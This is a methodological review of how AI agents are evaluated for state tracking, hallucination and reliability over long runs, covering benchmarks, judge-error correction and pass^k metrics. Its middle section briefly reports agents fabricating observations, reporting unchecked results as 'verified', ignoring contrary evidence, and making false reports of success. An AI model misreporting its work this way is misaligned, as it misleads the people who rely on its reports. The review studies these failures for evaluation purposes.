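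In one example, a model receives a nonprofit's accounting ledger and splits it into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can score the result by its similarity to the original. The score depends on meaning rather than wording. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg has no effect on the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. The model then performs the next pair of edits on its own output, and continues this way for ten pairs, or 20 edits.

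All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Scores after two edits poorly predicted scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

Models often completed a pair of edits almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more on another, so the steady decline in the averages is misleading. These sudden drops account for about 80% of the total damage. By the end, 55.2% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such drop. A user would therefore probably get either a document in fairly good condition or one with a serious fault.

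DELEGATE-52 measures whether recorded state survives a long series of edits, not whether a model remembers earlier steps. Each edit takes place in a fresh session, where the model receives only the current documents and an instruction. If a model drops a payment from a ledger in its third edit, it has no way of knowing in the fourth that the payment existed. It may then handle the remaining entries correctly and make no new state-tracking error, but the final ledger will still be wrong. Preserving recorded state is important for agents that store their progress in files, but it is a different ability from keeping track of changes within one run.

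In the main experiment, models rewrote documents in a single response, without tools. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code, their final scores were 6 points lower on average. The researchers acknowledge that a better harness might produce a different result.

The final document can match the original even if the model made errors along the way. If the model sorts the ledger into the wrong categories, merging the files may still restore the original perfectly. The model might also do only part of an edit, which makes the edit easier to undo. Laban and colleagues used a judge model to check for this in a sample of 12,409 edits and found that 16.7% were only partly carried out. The program also scores each pair of edits together, so its scores can't show which edit caused the damage.

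### Inferring the state without a database

To test agents that deal with customers, evaluators often compare the final state of a database with the expected one. Building a realistic test database can take months. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) replace the database with language models, an approach they call Proxy State-Based Evaluation. They developed it at PayPal for agents that handle shopping and account requests.

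Each test starts with a written scenario that gives the user's goal, the initial facts and the expected final state. One model plays the user and others play the tools. After every tool call, a tracker model reads the transcript so far and writes down the current state. If the agent asks a tool to add $200 to a balance and the tool reports success, the tracker raises the balance by $200. The simulated tools then use this inferred state to answer later requests. At the end, a judge model compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

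Chuang and colleagues ran 51 test scenarios ten times each. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting achieved the user's goal in 85.8% of runs, and the much smaller Qwen3-30B in 65.6%. Qwen3-30B succeeded in 74.8% of conversations with one or two turns but only 42.8% of those with five or more. Harder requests take more turns, so conversation length did not necessarily cause this drop.

The main weakness of this method is that the tracker must itself keep track of state, which is the ability being tested. If it misses a refund, the simulated tools will give the agent a wrong balance, and the judge may count the resulting error against the agent. To limit such errors, the tracker rereads the whole transcript each time instead of updating its previous answer. Chuang and colleagues report that human experts agreed with the judge models more than 90% of the time. That is good enough for comparing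 models with very different failure rates, but GPT-5 failed in only about 14% of runs. If the judge is wrong about even 5% of runs, the true failure rate could be considerably higher or lower. Agreement on the verdict also does not show that the tracker had every detail of the state right.

### Delaying the use of a fact

If an agent loses information over time, it should succeed less often when it has to wait longer before using what it has learned. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a security task. The agent explores a small simulated network and finds a randomly generated value. It then has to complete a series of 2, 8 or 20 other actions before using the value to reach the final result. Everything else about the task stays the same.

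Each model attempted each length five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only five. Shao and colleagues also recorded whether the agent ever saw the value it was supposed to reuse. Flash saw it in only six runs and succeeded in five of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore weren't memory failures, because it had never seen the value.

The experiment therefore shows very little about the effect of delay. Flash saw the value once in both the 2-action and 8-action versions, but four times in the 20-action version. Pro never failed, so its results show only that delays of up to 20 actions were not a serious obstacle for it.

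Shao and colleagues then ran a larger study with 92 versions of the task, each with 8 intervening actions. Flash had often tried to log in to a server instead of looking for information on the network's web services. In some runs, the researchers sent it a hint explaining which services were which, and in others a message of the same length with no useful content. Flash saw the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with the uninformative message. Across all conditions, it completed the task in 97.6% of the runs in which it saw the value.

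A newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, behaved very differently. The hint reduced the share of runs in which it saw the value from 98.9% to 79.1%, and the model completed only 36.1% of the runs in which it saw the value. This does not show that the newer model forgets more, because it might have failed during the intervening actions or after using the value correctly. Shao and colleagues did not determine the cause. A better measure of memory would be how often the model reused the value correctly in runs where it completed all the intervening actions.

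Even with that measure, the task would test recall more than state tracking, because the value never changes. An agent could also look the value up again, which is sensible but does not show that it remembered. To test tracking, evaluators could change the value partway through, let the agent observe the change, and check which value it then uses.

### Supplying the correct state

Evaluators can also tell the agent the correct state before each action and see whether its success rate rises. Rakhsha and colleagues tried this in ListWorld and two other games. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a particular value and can look at only one branching point at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

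Rakhsha and colleagues tested three kinds of help. The state aid gives the agent the current state, such as the current list in ListWorld. The planning aid gives it one small subtask that lies on an optimal route. After the agent has removed b in the earlier example, the subtask might be to remove d, and the agent would still have to work out d's position. The third aid deletes the history of earlier steps. They used it only together with the state aid, since an agent with neither the history nor the state aid would not know what had happened.

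Most of the experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The planning aid improved results for models of every size. The state aid helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it has not yet searched, and made little difference in GridWorld. In ListWorld, deleting the history of earlier steps helped most. Models did better without it even when they could see the current list, which suggests that the old information had been interfering.

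The aids also affected large and small models differently. Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger models harder versions of the games so that all the models started with similar success rates, and the larger models then gained more from the state aid. Deleting the history helped the two smaller Qwen3 models but harmed the two larger ones.

Besides supplying the state, the state aid shortens the model's reasoning, so the improvement it produces can't be treated as the share of failures caused by losing track. Without the aid, the model has to replay every earlier removal to find d's position, and it can make a mistake at each step, whereas with the aid it can read the position off the list. A useful control would be to have the agent write out the state before each action, in the same format as the aid. If the supplied state still produced better results, errors in the agent's own version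 would be a more likely explanation.

If the state aid makes no difference, the result is also ambiguous. The agent may already have been tracking the state well, or it may have ignored the aid or failed for another reason, such as poor planning.

### From games and small models to current agents

Games let evaluators calculate the correct state exactly, but they leave out much of what agents do in practice. ListWorld has no command for viewing the current list, whereas a coding agent can check which files exist before deleting one. The game therefore exaggerates the harm from losing track when an agent can easily look again. It is also too easy in other ways, because the state is one short list, only the agent can change it, and every change follows the same rule. In a real project, colleagues may change files while the agent is working, and the agent has to realise that it should check.

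The error rates also go out of date quickly. The final DELEGATE-52 score rose from 14.7% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The BeliefTrack rates of 43% to 99% come from models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. Neither benchmark's figures are reliable estimates for current agents.

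An effect may even reverse from one model to another. Deleting the history helped small models and harmed larger ones, and the same hint helped one generation of Gemini Flash and hindered another. Evaluators can reuse the test designs, but they need to repeat the measurements on the agent and harness they are assessing.

The biggest concern for the invented report is errors that left no trace. If the target in the ListWorld example had been [a, c, d, e], the agent would have finished after removing b, and it would not have mattered whether it knew the new positions. Similarly, in some of the eighteen runs that looked clean, the agent may have held wrong beliefs but never acted on them. The team could check by copying each transcript up to a point such as step 50 and asking the model about the state there. Asking in a copy avoids reminding the agent of anything in the original run. Until someone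 does this, the two runs that the readers found are best treated as a minimum.

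## Finding and labelling errors in transcripts

An agent's false belief may not appear in a transcript, and readers can miss errors that do appear or flag correct steps as errors. An error rate therefore depends on how evaluators labelled the transcripts and whether they measured their own mistakes.

### A labelling procedure

Labelling starts with a written protocol that defines each error and settles borderline cases. For their study of failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues wrote a protocol of about four pages, with 38 fields for each run. It includes a short decision tree for classifying errors, because readers otherwise disagree about the type. An error is a fabrication if the agent asserted something it never observed, and a wrong decision if the agent had adequate information but chose badly.

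Piloting a protocol shows where it does not work. Wang, Wen and colleagues tried theirs on 20 runs of varied length and found 14 points where the labels did not fit, such as when a run reached the right answer through a faulty process. They then revised the protocol and updated the pilot records. After such revisions, evaluators need to test the final version on fresh transcripts, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Otherwise, the protocol may work only on the examples used to develop it.

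Each label should point to a specific step. Model judges sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* advises making them cite the relevant lines. A citation also lets a second person check the label without rereading hundreds of steps. Labellers also need a "none of the above" option. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling agent transcripts, warns that forcing a choice among unsuitable categories can produce labels that are consistent but wrong.

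At least two people should label the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels or a model's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the model judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

Finally, the readers resolve their disagreements. Liu and colleagues' ten annotators discussed each disagreement until everybody accepted the reasoning behind the label, and they also reviewed the labels they had agreed on. Discussion probably improves the labels, but the final labels don't show how hard they were to assign. Evaluators should therefore publish the level of agreement before discussion.

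### Why raw agreement misleads

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations and marked the ones with a defect.

| | Reader B: defect | Reader B: no defect |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: defect | 8 | 7 |
| Reader A: no defect | 1 | 64 |

The readers agreed on 72 conversations, or 90%. But most of these were conversations neither had flagged, and two people who rarely flag anything will often agree by chance. If reader B had flagged nothing, they would still have agreed on 65 conversations, or 81%.

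Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Reader A flagged 15 of the 80 conversations and reader B flagged 9. If they had picked conversations at random at these rates, both would have flagged 2.1% of them and neither would have flagged 72.1%, so *p*ₑ is 74.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If reader B had flagged nothing, kappa would have been 0.

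The table also shows roughly how much each reader missed. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had overlooked a genuine defect. Reader B caught only 8 of the 15 defects reader A flagged, while reader A caught 8 of reader B's 9. Both readers may have missed the same subtle defects, so their true catch rates were probably lower.

A high kappa doesn't establish that the labels are correct. Wang, Bai and colleagues had two experts sort the failures in 40 runs into seven categories, and the experts' kappa was 0.61. The kappa between a model judge and one human annotator was 0.84. The judge applied the categories much as that annotator did, but this doesn't make it more accurate than the experts. All of the runs had failed, so the comparison could not show whether the judge would detect an error in a run that appeared to succeed. The researchers then used the judge to label failures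 across a collection of more than 3,100 runs.

### How well models find the faulty step

Liu and colleagues asked 13 models whether each run in their dataset contained a hallucination and, if so, which step was responsible. GPT-5 did best on the first question, with 70.6% correct, only modestly better than the 64% a judge would get by calling every run hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at locating the responsible step, with 41.1% correct, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

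Errors in tool use, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on these. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.6%, while GPT-5's 4.9% was below the 7.2% expected from guessing. Tool-use tasks were not especially hard for the human annotators, who agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of them before any discussion, more than in any other subject area. But the annotators had the correct answer and model-written solutions, which the models did not. Evaluators should therefore give a judge the expected result when they have one.

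Errors were also harder to locate in longer runs. GPT-5 located the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with at most five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Its overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read each run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found, though this used more than three times as many tokens.

These scores probably understate how well models would do on ordinary transcripts, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the four judges Liu and colleagues used to filter out easier runs. Newer models are also stronger. A judge's accuracy on one kind of error is poor evidence of its accuracy on another, since some errors are much easier to recognise. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a model judge chose the correct refusal label from four options in 99.0% of 400 samples.

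### A model's reading of 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University used a model for all the labels in their study. A separate instance of Claude read each transcript in full and completed the protocol. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed question-answering runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. The other seven came from a second public collection.

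For each run, Claude identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the failing output was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these faults were wrong decisions and 26% were fabrications.

However, "early" can mean the second step, because 59 of the runs came from a system whose median run length was nine steps. Choosing the earliest fault in each run also moves the median towards the start. These results therefore don't show that a 150-step run usually goes wrong around step 27.

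In 68 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, they never fully removed the error.

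The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every agent that noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. It therefore does not show that agents usually ignore such evidence. The finding is more useful as advice to evaluators, who can often look for contradictions within the transcript itself.

To check Claude's labels, Wang, Wen and colleagues compared them with the human labels in Who&When. Claude chose the same step in 40 of 88 runs and came within one step in 52 (59%). It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. They count an earlier step as compatible with the human label because the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude was looking for the first sign of trouble.

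That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the check easy to pass. A labeller that always chose the first step would never choose a later step than the human did. In a ten-step run, a random guess has about a 28% chance of being within one step of the right answer. On the longer runs, from Magentic-One, Claude came within one step only 45% of the time.

The comparison also tests only the location of the fault. No human checked whether Claude was right to call a fault a fabrication, or whether the evidence contradicted the error, so the 72% figure rests on one model's judgment. Automatic checks confirmed that Claude had filled in the fields properly, but not that the labels were correct. Only one instance labelled each run, so the study doesn't show whether a second reading would have produced the same labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for human agreement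 and expect that a human check might change some of the fault-type labels.

### Faults outside the model

The study's count of content-filter crashes in Magentic-One is more reliable because it comes from a text search of the transcripts. The crashes affected 45% of that system's runs in Who&When and none of the 126 runs from the other system. In 25 runs, the harness supplied the final answer after a crash. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the directing agent in 21 of these, most often the web-browsing agent.

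The human labellers may have been right that this agent had made a mistake. The crash ended the run, but the agents might have failed without it. Even so, counting the harness's answers as hallucinations would distort any comparison between the two systems, since only one of them crashed.

Faulty tasks can have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then asked model judges whether the agents' results should have counted as correct, and checked each task by hand. Half the tasks had faults, such as database errors or expected answers that conflicted with the airline's stated policy.

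When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A large rise was inevitable because agents had almost never passed the removed tasks, so it adds little to the evidence from the hand check that those tasks were faulty.

Evaluators should identify the source of a failure before labelling its type. They should report harness and task faults separately, and state whether the affected runs remain in the denominator.

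### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If evaluators know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can estimate the true error rate from the rate at which it flags steps. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. The judge's flags include the real errors it catches and the correct steps it mistakes for errors:

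flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate then gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

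Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.5% of its steps, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 steps, the expected counts are:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct steps | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.4% of steps, almost five times the true error rate, and fewer than one flag in five is correct. Yet it labels 98.0% of all steps correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would label 99.5% correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that high overall accuracy can hide a poor ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

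*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, reports results for a judge that checked 855 cases for breaches of confidentiality. The judge caught 61 of the 62 breaches but also flagged 95 cases that had none, so it flagged 18.2% of cases when the true rate was 7.3%.

The formula turns the 2.44% in the example back into 0.5%, but only if the specificity is exactly 98%. If it is 98.5%, the true rate is 1.1%, and if evaluators use 97.5%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, people would need to label roughly 3,000 correct steps. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

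This uncertainty comes from the human labels, so running the judge on more transcripts does not remove it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 human-checked examples per condition are too few for a precise corrected rate. More human-checked examples would help, but evaluators would still have to assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the transcripts they want to measure as on the human-checked ones.

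A judge's error rates can differ greatly between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's; a value of 0 would mean that its verdicts carried no information. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's error rates again before using it on a different agent.

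Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the judge's measured accuracy. They also examine when evaluators would get a better estimate from the human labels alone. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, human labels alone gave less variable estimates than any of the seven judges they tested. The advantage is even clearer in the example with 10,000 steps, where, by their formula, labelling a random sample by hand would give about a fifth of the variance of the judge-based estimate for the same number of human labels.

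When errors are rare, a judge is more useful as a filter. In the example, people could check all 244 flags and discard the 199 false alarms, so the judge's specificity would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing the remaining 45 errors by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 50. A large model may not be the best filter, though. Advani found that simple text classifiers caught four to eight times as many false reports of success as the best model judge, for the same amount of human review.

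Evaluators still have to measure the sensitivity, which is difficult when errors are rare. A random sample of 500 unflagged steps would probably contain none of the five missed errors. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests finding more examples with a broader search, or creating artificial ones.

### When readers find nothing

The correction is useless when the judge flags nothing, because with perfect specificity the formula estimates the true rate as zero regardless of how many errors the judge misses. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied, the automatic quality check flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects.

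In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described faults in the cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form had no category for state tracking, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. An evaluation can therefore report zero errors because of its form or software, even if the judge recorded them.

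The readers in the invented report may have had a similar problem if, for example, their form covered false sentences but not invented values in tool calls. Even with a good form, they would have missed some errors. Suppose they catch half of the runs that contain a hallucination, about the share of reader A's defects that reader B caught. The chance that they find nothing then depends on how many of the twenty runs contain one:

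| Runs with a hallucination | Chance that readers find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 6% |

The result is therefore good evidence against hallucinations in a large share of these runs, but one or two runs could still contain them. If the readers catch 90% of hallucinated runs, they would miss a single one 10% of the time and miss both of two 1% of the time.

The team could measure its readers' catch rate by inserting known hallucinations into copies of the transcripts and mixing them with unaltered ones. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test would probably overestimate the catch rate. The catch rate for state-tracking errors needs its own test. If it were also one half, the two runs the readers flagged would suggest that about four of the twenty runs had such errors, provided neither was a false alarm or a harness fault.

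## How step errors add up over a long run

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still go wrong in many of its long runs, because every step is another chance to make one. How many runs go wrong depends on the error rate per step, whether errors are spread evenly or clustered, and whether the agent can correct them.

### The simplest model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what has happened before, and any error ruins the run. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. To find how long a run can be before the success rate falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

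*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. It grows very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%:

| Accuracy per step | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success | 500-step runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 steps | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 693 steps | 61% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps | 95% |

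Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a single-step test. At these accuracies, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress on short tests can therefore appear to slow while agents are still rapidly improving at long tasks.

The same arithmetic converts a hallucination rate per step into a rate per run. If an agent hallucinates in 0.1% of steps, the share of 500-step runs with at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The average is half a hallucination per run, but some runs contain several, so fewer than half of the runs contain any. The 39% would be the agent's failure rate only if every hallucination ruined the run and nothing else did.

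In the invented report, the agent lost track of state in two of twenty runs of about 150 steps. If 10% of such runs contain an error, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.07% per step, and about 30% of 500-step runs would contain an error. Two failed runs are too few to establish the rate, and the 500-step estimate also depends on the formula's assumptions.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula uses the same error rate for every task. Suppose instead that an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that it will complete fewer than 1% of 500-step runs, but it will complete about 50%, almost all of them on the tasks where it never errs.

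The formula also treats errors as independent. If errors cluster in some runs, a smaller share of runs is affected at the same error rate per step. For example, ten errors spread evenly across ten runs affect every run, but ten errors in a single run leave the other nine error-free.

The last assumption is that the agent cannot recover. Suppose it errs in 1% of steps but promptly repairs nine out of ten errors. Then only 0.1% of steps contain an error that makes the run fail. Over 500 steps, 99.3% of runs contain an error but only 39% fail. An evaluator could correctly report either figure, but readers who mistook 99.3% for the failure rate would think the agent almost always fails.

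### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long run by having a model keep a running total. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to the total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. Because the task supplies the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only has to carry out the steps.

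The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. According to the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn was a poor predictor of its accuracy over the rest of the run.

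Models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did not have to keep a running total. They did worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This may have happened because the text grew longer, or because models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

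Even when the whole history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

If one error is enough to fail a run, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate, because it can begin only after the first error. It does raise the average error rate per step by adding errors to runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who puts that average into the formula will therefore predict too many runs with at least one error. If agents can recover from errors, self-conditioning can lower the success rate by making recovery less likely.

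The effect was largely absent in thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

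Other remedies were less successful. Asking models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, as deleting the history helped small models in Rakhsha and colleagues' list game. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent that has to obey an instruction from step 1 could lose that instruction if it saw only recent turns.

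In a separate test, models with reasoning had to add as many numbers as they could in a single turn while getting at least 80% of their answers correct. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions. These scores are from 2025, and all four developers have since released newer models, so the scores are not good estimates of what current agents can do.

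The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reread human annotations of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find an alternative, and the two causes are hard to tell apart without planted errors.

### Repeating the same task

Evaluators can also test reliability by giving an agent the same task several times. They use three similar names for the results:

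- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed.

A programmer who can generate five solutions and run tests to find one that works should look at pass@5. A company whose agent handles refunds cares more about pass^k, because every customer needs the agent to succeed. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance *p* of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k would be *p*ᵏ.

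Real results look very different. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or reconciling freight charges, using five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination had three attempts, totaling 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass@1, at 62.5%. It passed at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%.

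| Result of three attempts | Expected if every attempt had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Some succeed | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| None succeed | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Successes and failures therefore cluster by task. The agent may simply be able to do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so the clustering does not mean that one attempt influenced the next. Differences between harnesses explain little of the pattern, since in the Codex harness alone GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64.7% and a pass^3 of 54.7%, about twice the 27.1% that the formula predicts.

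Clustering also appears in older results. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 61% chance of passing, it would have passed all eight on only about 2% of tasks. The paper labels the 25% figure "pass@8", but by its own definition the figure is pass^8, so it is safer to check what a study counted than to rely on the label.

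Agents with the same pass@1 can differ in consistency. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon both passed 60.0% of attempts, but Fable passed all three attempts on 45.0% of tasks and Gemini on 48.3%. Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the grader. When Koc and colleagues had a model judge repeatedly grade 40 unchanged pieces of work, six received both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading tends to lower pass^3 and raise pass@3, which makes an agent look less consistent than it is.

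None of these figures measures hallucination. In the restaurant task, the agent had to choose a place that suited the whole party and name the files that supported its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent did not name the required files. Leaving out a source is different from inventing one, but either would lower the pass rate.

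Repeated runs would also help to interpret the invented report. The team ran each approved plan only once, so nobody can tell whether the agent would always lose track of state on those two tasks or might occasionally do so on any of the twenty. The team could find out what is wrong with the two tasks in the first case, but would need a safeguard for all twenty in the second.

### Measuring decline on longer tasks

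The median ShellBench run took only one to three minutes, depending on the harness. Khanal and colleagues tested repeated attempts at longer tasks. They sorted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

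Their first metric, the reliability decay curve, plots success against task length. They define it with pass^k, although their main curves show pass@1. As tasks got longer, average pass@1 in the basic harness fell from 76.3% to 59.8% and then 50.5%, before rising slightly to 52.1% on the longest tasks. Model rankings also changed, with GLM-4.5 Air going from first on the shortest tasks (94.9%) to fourth on the longest (66.7%).

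The second metric gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1. For a slow database query, finding the cause earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. Partial credit can mislead when the parts depend on each other, since an agent that speeds up the query but corrupts the data could still score 0.80.

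The variance amplification factor is the variance of results on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. The four best models had factors of 2.37 to 2.60, and the other six were at 1.26 or below. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability and advise choosing models that have both a high factor and high success on long tasks.

That advice is mistaken, because the factor adds little information beyond the pass rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of shorter tasks and 48.8% of longer ones. Calculated from these rates alone, the variance is 1.26 times as high on the longer tasks, which is exactly the model's reported factor. Strong models have high factors because their pass rates start near 100% and fall towards 50%. A model that passed 95% of tasks at every length would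 have a factor of about 1 and would be a better choice than any of these models.

The fourth metric is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour collapses. It measures the entropy of the agent's tool use over five calls, which is zero if the agent uses one tool and rises as it spreads its calls over more. A run counts as a "meltdown" if entropy rises above 1.711 bits. DeepSeek V3 exceeded this threshold in 19% of the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although they were among the best models. Khanal and colleagues attribute these meltdowns to more ambitious strategies.

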